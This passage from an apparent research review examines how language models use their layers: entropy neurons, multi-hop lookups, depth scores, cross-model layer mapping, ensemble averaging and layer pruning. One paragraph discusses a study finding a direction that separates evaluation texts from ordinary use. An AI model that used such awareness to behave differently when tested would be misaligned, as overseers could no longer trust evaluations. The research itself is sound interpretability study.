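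If $n$ is half as long as $x$, a score difference of 3 shrinks to 2.68, but the ranking stays the same. With only two tokens, the probability of the leading token falls from 95% to 94%. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, shrinking the score differences this way can spread the probabilities out much more.

To confirm the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues fixed individual neurons in GPT-2 Small at their average activity and measured the change in the model's loss. They then repeated this while holding the normalization factor constant. This hardly changed the results for 100 random neurons, but it made the effect of six entropy neurons much smaller, in some cases a small fraction of the original. They found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. They also found token frequency neurons, which shift the prediction toward or away from the overall frequencies of tokens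 in the training text.

Lower confidence can help because training penalizes confident mistakes heavily. In one passage, GPT-2 Small wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and an entropy neuron reduced the loss by spreading the probabilities. The same neuron responds to repetition. The researchers gave the model a sequence of 100 tokens twice in a row. When they held the neuron at its average activity from the first copy, the entropy of the predictions, a measure of how spread out they are, fell by up to 70% on the second. Disabling three induction heads in earlier layers also made the neuron much less active. The neuron therefore uses a result from earlier layers, but no later layer can use its output, so it fits the narrow definition of refinement.

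Later work supports this account. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that disabling the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium lowered entropy by over 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. In versions of the model retrained to work without normalization, disabling them had almost no effect on the loss. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons in models before and after they were trained to follow instructions, so these neurons can't explain why that training changes a model's confidence.

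Stolfo and colleagues chose the final layer because no later layer can complicate the effect of its neurons. Their results therefore show how one late layer can affect the current prediction without writing anything that other layers use. They do not establish that the dozens of layers between the middle and the top of a large model work the same way.

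## Whether multi-step problems use more layers

Multi-step problems offer another way to look for reusable results in later layers. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model can look up the performer, John Lennon, and then his spouse, Yoko Ono. If layer 20 finds Lennon, the model must use that result to look up Ono in layer 21 or above, because information within a pass moves only upward. A third step would need a still higher layer. If models solve problems this way, the layers that matter should shift upward as the number of steps grows. Csordás and colleagues tested this prediction and found no such shift.

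The prediction applies only to steps that depend on one another. For example, a model could do the seven additions needed to sum eight numbers in three consecutive steps, by adding four pairs, then two pairs of sums, then the last two sums.

### Erasing one token's stream

Residual erasure finds the layer up to which an answer still depends on the information at one token's position. The experimenter replaces the stream that leaves layer $l$ at position $t$ with an average stream from the same depth and leaves all other positions alone:

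$$\bar{h}_{l+1}^{(t)} = \tilde{h}_{l+1}, \qquad \bar{h}_{l+1}^{(t')} = h_{l+1}^{(t')} \quad \text{for } t' \neq t.$$

Csordás and colleagues erased a token at a given layer by replacing its hidden state with $\tilde{h}_{l+1}$, an average over many tokens from GSM8K problems that holds almost nothing specific to the text. They then ran the layers above as usual and measured the largest change in the predicted probabilities of any answer token. If erasing a token at layer 10 changes the answer but erasing it at layer 20 does not, the information from that token that affects the answer has moved to other positions by layer 20.

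If a model retrieves each number in "(5 + 3) × 2 − 4" only at the step that uses it, it would use the 5 first and the 4 last, so the 4 should stay important up to a higher layer than the 5. On a chart with tokens from left to right and layers from bottom to top, the upper edge of the important region would rise to the right.

Csordás and colleagues checked the result with integrated gradients, a standard method for dividing a model's output among its inputs. For an output $F$, an actual input $x$ and a neutral baseline $x'$, the share of input $i$ is

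$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

If $F = x_1 x_2$, the input is (3, 4) and the baseline is (0, 0), $x_1$ and $x_2$ each get a share of 6, and the shares add up to the output of 12. An ordinary gradient measures only the effect of a tiny change to the actual input, and that effect can be close to zero when the model is already almost certain of its answer. Averaging the gradient along the path from the baseline avoids this problem. Csordás and colleagues took gradients only from the answer tokens, so the shares reflect what mattered for predicting the answer, not the question.

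On a basic arithmetic problem in Llama 3.1 8B, both methods showed that all the tokens mattered about equally until the middle of the stack and very little above it. Later numbers did not stay important through more layers than earlier ones. The 70B model gave the same result. The results were less clear for a two-hop question, which requires two lookups like those for Lennon and Ono, but there was still no sign of useful computation in the second half of the layers. The Qwen 3 models used more layers than the Llama models, but no more for later steps than for earlier ones. Residual erasure can detect when deeper steps use more layers, since it showed this pattern in small transformers that the researchers trained from scratch on arithmetic.

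A flat edge rules out the possibility that the model fetches each number from its original position just before using it. But the model could also copy all the numbers to the answer position by the middle layers and work through them there. Erasing the 4 at its original position would then have no effect above the middle layers, even if the model subtracted it at layer 25. In Llama 3.1 70B, the skipping experiments are evidence against a long chain of such steps in the second half, because late layers hardly affected one another.

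### The depth score

To test more than a few prompts, Csordás and colleagues summarized each skipping experiment in one number, the depth score. They use the version that measures only future tokens, with the dividing point inside the answer. For each skipped layer $l$, they average the largest relative changes in the higher layers' contributions to get the layer's effect, $e_l$. The depth score is the average layer number, weighted by these effects:

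$$d = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{L} l\,e_l}{\sum_{m=1}^{L} e_m}.$$

Here the layers are numbered from 1. Suppose a four-layer model has effects of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0. The last effect is always zero because no layer comes after the top one. The score is

$$d = \frac{1(0.9) + 2(0.6) + 3(0.3) + 4(0)}{0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0} = \frac{3.0}{1.8} \approx 1.67.$$

If a harder problem changed the effects to 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0, the score would rise from 1.67 to 2. If it doubled every effect instead, the score would stay the same. The score therefore measures a shift toward higher layers, but not a general increase in how much the layers depend on one another.

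Csordás and colleagues computed depth scores on MATH, which contains competition problems sorted by difficulty, and MQuAKE, which contains factual questions with a known number of hops. They used 20 random examples for each difficulty level or number of hops. The score didn't rise with difficulty on MATH or with the number of hops on MQuAKE, and neither did a version based on changes in later predictions instead of later contributions. This was true for the 8B and 70B Llama models and three sizes of Qwen 3. Curth and colleagues, by contrast, found limited signs of extra depth on their family puzzles.

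### Two lookups in one pass

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for the separate steps directly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They replaced the model's MLPs with a more interpretable approximation, built from 30 million features that often correspond to recognizable concepts, and traced which features influenced which others on this prompt. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin".

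To check this in the original model, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, which weakened the Texas features but left those for naming a capital mostly unchanged. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that Haiku used the state as an intermediate result, though it also used a direct route from Dallas to Austin. Their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose successful cases to present. The example shows that a model can combine steps within one pass, but not how common this is or whether it continues into the second half of the layers.

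Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, identified the layers where six open models perform the two lookups. They built 82,020 two-hop queries from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and excluded those that a model could answer with part of the query missing. For example, a model that still answers "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of Imagine is" may not need to look up the performer.

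Biran and colleagues used a method called Patchscopes to see what a vector encodes. They inserted a vector from the query into a second prompt that lists names with short descriptions, and counted Lennon as encoded in the vector if the model continued with "John Lennon". They looked for Lennon, the bridge entity, at the last token of "Imagine", and for Ono, the target, at the last token of the query. The table gives the average layer at which each first appeared when the model answered correctly. The last column gives the average layer at which an MLP's output first ranked the predicted token highest under the logit lens.

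| Model | Layers | Bridge entity readable | Target readable | MLP promotes answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 | 25.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 | 33.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 | 27.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 | 68.0 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 | 20.5 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 | 22.4 |

In every model, the bridge entity appears before the target, as predicted. But in Llama 3 70B, both appear in the first 40% of the layers. This is compatible with the claim that the second half mostly refines a prediction, because the late MLPs could be converting an answer the model already has into output form.

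But Patchscopes may place the target too early. Biran and colleagues inserted each vector at every layer of the second prompt and counted a success if any of three generated texts contained the right name. When they insert a vector at a low layer, most of the layers can still process it, so a vector that encodes only "Lennon" and "spouse" might become "Ono" during the second run. The tuned lens has a similar weakness. The second lookup in the 70B model could therefore happen anywhere between about layer 31 and layer 68, so this experiment alone can't establish that it happens in the first half.

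The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes work in which early layers identify the bridge entity and later layers use it, and other work in which models carry out the parts of a compound instruction at different depths. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) found a different order in GPT-J, an older open model. At the last token of three-hop questions that GPT-J answered correctly, the final answer could be decoded with Patchscopes at layer 5 on average, but the two bridge entities only at about layers 10 and 11. A model that worked strictly from hop to hop couldn't have the answer first. GPT-J may have used a direct association for some questions, or the lookup may have been completed during the Patchscopes decoding.

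### When the second lookup comes too late

Models often store both facts but still fail to combine them. Biran and colleagues suggest that the second lookup sometimes starts in too late a layer. A fact stored in the MLPs of layers 5 to 15 can be retrieved only in those layers. If the information about Lennon reaches the last token at layer 20, the layers that store "Lennon's spouse is Ono" have already run at that position, and the model would need a second copy of the fact in its later layers.

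Back-patching tests this by copying a vector from a higher layer into a lower layer at the same position in a second run of the same query. The lower layers can then process a result that normally appears only above them. Among queries that a model had answered wrongly even though it could recall both facts, at least one back-patch gave the right answer for 32–66%, depending on the model and position. In Llama 3 70B, the rate was about 57% at the subject token and 58% at the last token.

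These figures count a query as fixed if any combination of source and target layer works. An 80-layer model has 3,160 such combinations, so some correct answers could occur by chance. A comparison with equally many random changes would show how much of the success depends on the particular vectors. In Llama 2 13B, the successes at the last token do fit the explanation, because they came mostly from moving a vector from an upper layer to a lower one. In four of the six models, the bridge entity also appeared at a higher layer on average when the model failed, although in Llama 2 7B the difference was only 0.2 layers.

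*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models could combine an invented fact with a natural one but not with another invented one, possibly because fine-tuning stored each invented fact in a form that worked for direct questions but not for a second lookup. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly found that models that knew the individual facts generalized when the second hop followed patterns from training but failed when it didn't. To fix this, it proposes an architecture that passes the stream through the same layers repeatedly, so that information has the same format for both hops.

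### Reusing the same mechanism

Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have found mechanisms that span several layers, including those Lindsey and colleagues describe. They argue that these mechanisms combine low-level operations into a higher-level one in a fixed way. They know of no evidence for what they call higher-level conditional composition, in which a mechanism sometimes produces the output directly and sometimes supplies an intermediate result to another high-level mechanism.

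An arithmetic example from Lindsey and colleagues comes close to this description. When Haiku completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27, its features for adding 4 and 5 push it toward saying "9". When other features signal that more steps follow, the addition features also activate circuits that use 9 in the multiplication. The researchers treat the example only as suggestive of a general strategy, since it comes from a single traced prompt.

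Later evidence from Llama 3.1 8B is stronger. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied questions such as "what month is six months after August?" and found that the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The model uses the same mechanism, in the MLP of layer 18, to add ordinary numbers, weekdays and hours.

They located it by training a search to find a few directions in the stream that carry one piece of information, such as the starting month. If the directions are right, swapping the stream's components along them between two prompts should make the model answer as if the starting month had changed. Swapping the starting month worked almost every time just before the layer 18 MLP. Just after it, the success rate was about 80 percentage points lower, while swaps of the resulting month now worked almost perfectly, which showed that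 the MLP had combined the two inputs.

Feucht and colleagues then swapped results between tasks. When they inserted the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February". Its accuracy with such swaps was close to its normal level on months. When they instead inserted the result of "six months after August" into an addition problem, the model answered 14, never a month. Swaps in this direction gave the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too large. The model also distinguished between sums such as 9 and 21, although both correspond to September.

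Most of this computation happens in 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that MLP. When Feucht and colleagues set these neurons' output to zero, accuracy on ordinary addition fell from 95% to 24%. Disabling all the other neurons in the MLP instead lowered it only to 86%.

The same neurons supply the answer to an addition problem and an intermediate result in a question about months, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that models don't reuse high-level mechanisms flexibly. Turning 14 into "February" seems to be a separate step and not just formatting, as turning it into the token "14" would be. It requires subtracting 12, and it often fails after the addition has succeeded. For questions about months that the model answered wrongly, such as twenty months after October, the swaps still recovered the correct sum in 63% of cases. Feucht and colleagues did not study how the conversion works, and they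 tested only one model.

Layer 18 is just past the middle of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers, and the circular pattern that represents months and weekdays becomes readable at the last token only at layers 22 to 25. At least some late layers therefore use a result from another layer in the second half at the same token position, which a test limited to future tokens could not detect.

The model also cannot repeat the mechanism at a given position, because the stream there passes through layer 18 only once. A problem with two dependent additions at the same position would need another adder in a later layer. A model that reuses a mechanism across different tasks may therefore still be unable to apply it repeatedly within one task, as longer problems would require.

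Work on Claude also places the flexible use of intermediate results before the final layers. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) comment on the paper that introduced the Jacobian lens. They say that it finds reportable representations "within a band of intermediate layers". Once a representation of France is active there, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. Locating the representations within a single band is not precise enough to test the prediction about depth, because two successive steps could both fall within it.

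### Why the depth score could miss a shift

Csordás and colleagues conclude that models use a fixed amount of computation for every problem, and say it remains unknown how models solve harder problems this way. The depth score alone is weak evidence for such a general conclusion.

Twenty examples per level are enough to detect only fairly large shifts. Suppose the score varies between problems with a standard deviation of four layers. The difference between two averages of 20 problems then has a standard error of about 1.3 layers, so it would have to reach about 2.5 layers to be distinguishable from chance. An extra hop might move the score less than that. If it moved a fifth of the total effect eight layers later and left the rest in place, the score would rise by only 1.6 layers. A steady trend over several levels would be easier to detect.

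The labels may also be a poor measure of how many consecutive steps a model needs. A MATH problem can be difficult because it requires an unfamiliar idea rather than a long solution. If the model's input includes a worked solution, most of the steps are already written down, so a difficult problem may need no more computation per token than an easy one.

Hop counts have a different problem, which is that a question with four hops on paper could take a model a single lookup. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, point out that a model may have seen the first and last entities together in training and learned to associate them. It might then answer which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born without working out the year. To avoid this, they exclude questions whose first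 entity and answer might have appeared together.

Models can also work in parallel on problems that people solve step by step. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one set of features estimates that the sum is near 92, another computes that the last digit is 5, and the model combines the two to get 95. When asked how it did this, however, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. So the number of steps in a person's method doesn't reliably indicate how many layers a model needs.

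The most serious limitation is that the depth score counts only effects on future tokens. Biran and colleagues found that the second lookup happens at the last token of the question, where the model predicts the first token of the answer. Csordás and colleagues place the dividing point inside the answer and measure only after it, so the score never includes that prediction. Once the model has written "Yoko", it can predict "Ono" largely from that name. The second lookup could therefore move up by ten layers without changing the depth score. Residual erasure measures the first answer token, but it cannot follow steps at the position that predicts that token, because erasing the stream there changes the prediction at any depth.

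The null result is therefore good evidence that longer problems don't make late layers more important for the rest of the answer, but much weaker evidence that the model doesn't combine results in sequence before it begins to answer. A better test would use questions without shortcuts, track the first answer token, and swap intermediate results at each layer, as Feucht and colleagues did, to see whether the last step happens in later layers as hops are added.

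### Writing the steps down

Current models can do some multi-step reasoning without writing out the steps. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tested models on questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death, and allowed no intermediate text. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions correctly, while Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%. The drop with a third hop is what one would expect if models have difficulty fitting more dependent steps into one pass, but the scores don't show which layers the models used.

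Chain of thought removes this constraint by turning an intermediate result into text. If a model writes "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon", the name re-enters the stack at the first layer. The second lookup can then use any layer that might store a fact about Lennon's spouse. Biran and colleagues expect chain of thought to be far more effective than back-patching if the only goal is to answer multi-hop questions well. The invented-fact experiments are consistent with this, since the fine-tuned models answered two-hop questions accurately when they could write out the intermediate fact.

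Writing also increases the number of layers that can act one after another. A single pass through an 80-layer model allows at most 80 layers in sequence. If the model writes 50 tokens, each depending on the one before, the sequence can be 4,000 layers long without any single pass having to go deeper. When the model writes "3 × 4 = 12, and 12 − 2 = 10", it can do the multiplication in one pass and the subtraction in a later one, using the same layers for both.

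Csordás and colleagues see two further advantages. The model can learn the intermediate steps directly from training text, and choosing a definite token removes small errors from the intermediate result. One drawback is that the model learns to write out steps mainly where people do. Research papers rarely show their arithmetic, for example, so a model that imitates them may attempt a calculation in one pass when it needs several.

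## Whether deeper models compute anything new

Deeper language models score better on benchmarks, even though later computations seem to make little use of what the later layers add. Csordás and colleagues compared 132 base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, using a regression to predict each model's leaderboard score from its number of layers, residual stream width and MLP width. Depth was a highly significant predictor (p < 0.0001), and it remained one when they grouped the models by family.

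The regression doesn't prove that extra layers cause the improvement, because it doesn't control for the amount or quality of training data. Grouping models by family only partly corrects for this. In a controlled comparison in the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), a 36-layer model consistently beat a 9-layer model with the same 1.01 billion parameters. However, *The Depth Delusion* (2026) claims that layers beyond a critical depth make predictions worse.

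Extra layers could help by computing things that a shallower model has too few layers to compute, such as a further step that builds on earlier results. They could also help by doing the same computation more accurately.

### Mapping a small model onto a larger one

To find out which, Csordás and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, with Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. Both models divide text into the same tokens, so the researchers could compare the two streams position by position. They trained a separate linear map from every layer of the small model to every layer of the large one, 1,344 maps in all. For layer $m$ of the small model and layer $l$ of the large one, the relative error is

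$$\frac{\|h_l^{14B} - f_{lm}(h_m^{1.5B})\|}{\|h_l^{14B}\|},$$

where $f_{lm}$ is the trained map. A perfect map has an error of 0, and a map that always outputs zero has an error of 1.

Csordás and colleagues reasoned that if a 48-layer model did new computations, these would be hard to predict from a 28-layer model, so only about 28 of the larger model's layers should be predictable. They found that layers at the same relative depth predicted each other best, so layer 12 of 48, for example, should match layer 7 of 28. On a chart of all the pairs, the best matches form a diagonal from corner to corner. They conclude that the large model is more likely a "stretched out" version of the small one than one that does entirely new computations.

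The diagonal is good evidence against the simplest alternative, that the 14B model repeats the small model's 28 stages and then adds 20 of its own. If it did, each layer of the small model would match the same-numbered layer of the 14B model, and the 14B model's layers after 28 would have no match.

Training the maps took 80 GPU-days, and the researchers tested only this one pair of models. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) provides broader support, comparing 24 open models from five companies, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Wolfram and Schein ran 2,048 web texts through each model, without training maps, and recorded each text's ten nearest neighbours at every layer, meaning the ten other texts with the most similar vectors. For one text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B shared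 seven of the ten neighbours, whereas two random sets of ten would share 0.05 on average. The ten neighbours at layer 30 of the Llama model were all different from those at layer 10, and six of them also appeared at layer 40 of the Gemma model.

Wolfram and Schein found a statistically significant diagonal for every pair of models, but the stretching isn't always even. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers, so the first match in the example pairs a layer 31% of the way up one model with a layer 48% of the way up the other.

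### Other explanations for the diagonal

Some similarity is unavoidable because the lowest layers of all these models must represent the tokens of a text, and the highest layers must represent a prediction of the next token. If the stream changes gradually in between, layers at similar relative depths may look most alike even when two models reach their predictions in different ways. Comparing models from different companies doesn't remove this problem, since they all learn the same task from similar text.

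Low errors are also weak evidence that a layer does nothing new, because each stream carries forward most of what earlier layers wrote. Suppose the large model's stream has length 10 and a layer adds a new result of length 1, perpendicular to the rest. A map that predicts everything except the new result has a relative error of only 0.10. If ten layers each add such a result, the error is only 0.30. Predicting each layer's contribution instead of the whole stream would be a better test, because a map that missed the new result would then have an error of 1.

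A diagonal of low errors suggests that both models accumulate information but also lose some of it, or make it harder to extract, in higher layers, at similar relative depths. If the models only accumulated information, the upper layers of the small model would still hold whatever its lower layers had held, and a linear map could in principle recover it. Those upper layers would then predict the lower layers of the large model well, and the low errors would fill a triangle instead. The position of the best match is therefore more informative than the size of the error.

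Even an accurate map between two models' residual streams doesn't show that the models compute a result in the same way. One model might compute that 3 times 4 is 12, while another retrieves an answer memorized in training. The map could succeed once both streams contained 12. It could also perform a missing step itself, just as a tuned lens can turn "Texas" into "Austin" before the model has done so.

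Researchers often compare networks by model stitching, which feeds the mapped vector into the rest of the second network and checks whether that network still works. Adding this to the Qwen experiment would test whether the parts of the stream that the map gets wrong matter for the answer. Stitching has limits, though. According to *Model Alignment Search* (2025), the map can draw on directions in the first network that have no effect on that network's behaviour. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) reports that networks trained to rely on different visual cues could still be stitched together. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) requires a good map in each direction to establish that two representations hold the same information about a task. Csordás and colleagues mapped only from small to large, which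 is the right direction for finding something new in the large model but not enough to show that the two are equivalent.

One result seems to contradict simple stretching in the same two sizes of Qwen 2.5, but it is weak evidence about where the larger model computes anything. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, looked for a direction in the stream that distinguishes texts used to test a model from texts in ordinary use. The separation was clearest at a relative depth of 0.96 in the 1.5B model and 0.021 in the 14B model. A depth of 0.021 corresponds to layer 1 of 48, and Manek read the stream as it entered each layer. The best result in the 14B model therefore seems to come from the token embeddings, before any layer had run, and may reflect different words in the two kinds of text.

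### Three measures of effective depth

If larger models only stretch the same computation, the change from building features to refinement should always come at about the same relative depth. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, tested this in Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They call the layer where the change happens the effective depth, and they define it in three ways:

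- **Cosine:** the layer where the average cosine similarity between contributions and the stream changes from negative to positive.
- **KL divergence:** the layer where the divergence between the logit lens prediction and the final one falls below half of its maximum.
- **Overlap:** the layer where the five most probable tokens under the logit lens first overlap with the final five by more than 30%.

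For each size, they tested a base model, a version trained to follow instructions, and a version that DeepSeek trained on the long written reasoning of its R1 model. The texts came from HellaSwag (which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday description), GSM8K, and AIME 2024 (a high-school maths competition).

Hu and colleagues conclude that effective depth is a roughly constant share of the stack, but the share depends heavily on the definition. Apart from two outliers, it is 0.56–0.75 by cosine, 0.75–0.95 by KL divergence and 0.86–0.97 by overlap. The 7B base model has a cosine value of 0.43 on GSM8K but 0.61 on both other datasets. The 1.5B reasoning model has a KL value of 0.07 on GSM8K, which would mean the model starts refining its prediction at the second layer. Its values on the other datasets are 0.75 and 0.89, so a brief early dip in the divergence may have satisfied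 the definition. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable, especially the two that use the logit lens.

The number of layers above the effective depth gives a different impression from the ratios. The table shows the range across the three versions and three datasets, excluding the two outliers.

| Model size | Layers | Left above, by cosine | Left above, by KL | Left above, by overlap |
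|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 7–11 | 3–7 | 3–4 |
| 7B | 28 | 7–11 | 2–4 | 1–3 |
| 14B | 48 | 15–21 | 5–8 | 2–3 |
| 32B | 64 | 17–21 | 3–8 | 2–5 |

If all parts of the stack grew in proportion to depth, the 64-layer model would have more than twice as many layers above the change as the 28-layer models. Measured by overlap, there are between one and five such layers at every size. Measured by cosine, the number roughly doubles from the 28-layer models to the 48-layer model but hardly grows from there to the 64-layer model. The claim that larger models contain a growing number of layers that only refine is therefore supported only by the cosine measure, and only by the increase between 28 and 48 layers. The four sizes include only three depths, and the comparison is less clean because the 1.5B and 7B base models are specialized for maths.

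The disagreement also affects the claim that the change happens in the middle of the stack. That describes Llama 3.1 70B fairly well, but in Qwen 2.5 even the cosine usually changes sign about 60–70% of the way up. The lens measures put the change in the last quarter or later. Part of the difference comes from the choice of threshold. If the KL divergence stays at its maximum until layer 40 of 80 and then falls steadily to zero, it starts to fall at 50% of the depth but reaches half its maximum only at 75%, so the same curve can place the change at either depth.

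If the lens measures are taken literally, Qwen models spend most of their layers building features, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that they underuse their depth. Hu and colleagues also skipped layers and found that those in the second half had much less influence on later computation and on the output. Together with the lens results, this means that a long stretch of layers has little effect on future tokens but comes before the current prediction is settled. Those layers might be working out the current answer, or moving an answer the model already has into the directions that the output matrix reads.

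The comparison with DeepSeek's reasoning models is more convincing because it holds size and architecture constant. On GSM8K, the cosine changes sign at layer 30 in both the 14B base model and its reasoning version. In the 32B models, it changes sign at layer 46 in the base version and layer 42 in the reasoning version. The lens measures don't show a consistent increase either. The reasoning models probably do better because they write longer solutions, not because they compute in more steps per token.

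Hu and colleagues also report that effective depth hardly depends on task difficulty. In all four instruction-tuned models, however, the cosine changes sign three to five layers later on GSM8K than on HellaSwag. It changes sign one to three layers earlier on AIME than on GSM8K, even though AIME is much harder. The kind of text seems to matter a little, but the shift doesn't follow difficulty. These measures can also miss extra computation that starts earlier instead of ending later. Curth and colleagues trained models on family puzzles, and some of them used more of their earlier layers as the puzzles got longer.

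### Averaging over similar layers

Depth could also improve predictions without any new kind of computation, if many layers make similar estimates and their different errors average out. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) call this ensemble averaging in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* and compare it with two other possibilities. In compositional assembly, each layer builds a higher level of abstraction from the results below it. In procedural assembly, the layers follow a smooth path from input to output, and more layers allow smaller steps.

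Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, give an exact formula for the gain from averaging in a simplified model. Let $A$ be the average squared error of a single layer's estimate, and let $C$ be the average product of the errors of two different layers, which measures how much error they share. The average of $L$ estimates then has the squared error

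$$C + \frac{A - C}{L}.$$

If $A$ is 1 and $C$ is 0.2, the error is 0.28 with 10 layers, 0.22 with 40 and 0.21 with 80. Doubling the depth always halves the part of the error that the layers don't share, but that part soon becomes small. Removing one of the 80 layers and averaging the rest raises the error only from 0.2100 to 0.2101. Each layer would seem dispensable in a skipping experiment, and no layer would depend on another's result, but a deeper model would still predict better. This would resolve the puzzle and explain why returns diminish.

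To see whether real models improve in this way, Liu and colleagues used 203 measurements from the Chinchilla experiments, in which DeepMind trained models of many sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted the formula

$$\text{loss} = \frac{c_m}{m^{\alpha_m}} + \frac{c_L}{L^{\alpha_L}} + \frac{c_D}{D^{\alpha_D}} + E,$$

where $m$ is the width, $L$ the number of layers, $D$ the number of training tokens and $E$ the loss that no model can avoid. Averaging predicts $\alpha_L = 1$, and the fit gave 1.2 ± 0.3. It gave 1.1 ± 0.2 when they left out the first and last layers, which behave differently from the rest. The formula matched the measured losses to within 0.4% on average. But Liu and colleagues assumed its form instead of deriving it, and the deeper Chinchilla models also tend to be wider, which makes it difficult to separate the two effects.

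Changes in the direction of the residual stream give some independent support. In Pythia 410M, the middle layers turn the stream by similar small angles for 99.6% of tokens. Across Pythia models of different depths, the average angle shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/L$, where $L$ is the number of layers. If layers made equal, perpendicular contributions, the angle would shrink only as $1/\sqrt{L}$, so quadrupling the number of layers would halve the angle instead of quartering it. The growth of the stream therefore doesn't explain the whole decline.

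Neighbouring layers also add vectors in quite different directions, which counts against a smooth path. Liu and colleagues tested for compositional assembly by checking whether some tokens stop changing early, as simple inputs might. Only 0.4% of tokens did, and the ones they examined were the first tokens of documents. This is weaker evidence against compositional assembly, because a model could finish combining results early on an easy token and still keep adjusting the prediction.

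To distinguish averaging from a smooth path, Liu and colleagues trained networks of 6 to 48 layers to imitate a 128-layer network. When every layer of the large network had the same weights, so that its residual stream followed a smooth path, the imitators' loss fell roughly as $1/L^3$ after enough training. When each layer had its own random weights, the loss fell as $1/L$, close to the Chinchilla result. However, the smooth case also gave an exponent near 1 when training was incomplete, and training was especially slow when the large network was very confident in its outputs, as language models often are about the next token. The exponent alone therefore doesn't show whether language models average or follow a smooth path, and Liu and colleagues accept that other mechanisms could produce the same pattern.

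They also leave open why layers would come to make similar estimates. Peng and colleagues propose that the softmax in attention is the cause, because it lets every layer attend directly to the relevant tokens. They had small attention-only models predict the average label of the two examples, from a labelled set, that were closest to a new one. With softmax attention, the loss above its floor fell roughly as $1/L$. Without the softmax, extra layers stopped helping after one or two. But the main version of the model is designed so that every layer reads the same fixed examples and the output is an average of the layers' estimates. The experiment therefore shows that softmax layers can make errors that partly cancel, but not that the layers of a language model would work this way. Versions closer to a standard transformer showed similar signs, though Peng and colleagues have no clear theory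 of why.

Pure averaging can't be the whole explanation, because skipping an early layer of Llama strongly changes what the later layers add. Averaging fits the second half of the model much better, where the layers hardly affect one another. Liu and colleagues allow for this with a weaker form of composition, in which groups of layers do different jobs in sequence and averaging happens within each group. In Pythia 12B, for example, they found one group that retrieves information about the Space Needle and a later one that uses it to produce "Seattle". If a deeper model mainly has larger groups, layers at the same relative depth will match, as they do in the linear maps between Qwen models. A deeper model could also have an extra group for a new step, but if the vectors that group added were short, they would barely affect those maps.

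## Removing layers and scoring what is left

If late layers mostly average similar estimates, a model should still work without many of them. Researchers looking for smaller and cheaper models have tested this by layer pruning, deleting layers and scoring the rest of the model on benchmarks. Csordás and colleagues traced how removing one layer changes what later layers add, whereas pruning studies usually delete layers at every position, often several at once, and record only the benchmark scores.

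### Half of Llama 2 70B

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, deleted blocks of neighbouring layers from seven open models with 32 to 80 layers. To choose a block of $n$ layers, they measured the angle between the stream that enters it and the stream that leaves it, at the last token of each text:

$$d(l, n) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\frac{h_l \cdot h_{l+n}}{\|h_l\|\,\|h_{l+n}\|}.$$

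This angular distance is 0 if the two streams point the same way and 0.5 if they are perpendicular. Gromov and colleagues averaged it over many texts, deleted the block of layers with the smallest average and joined the layers on either side. They then "healed" the model by training a small number of added weights on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text.

The measure gives late blocks smaller distances even if every layer contributes equally. In the 80-layer baseline of equal, perpendicular contributions, a block of 20 layers has a distance of 0.25 if it starts at layer 20 and 0.17 if it starts at layer 60. In the real models, the smallest distances were also mostly in late blocks that did not include the last layer.

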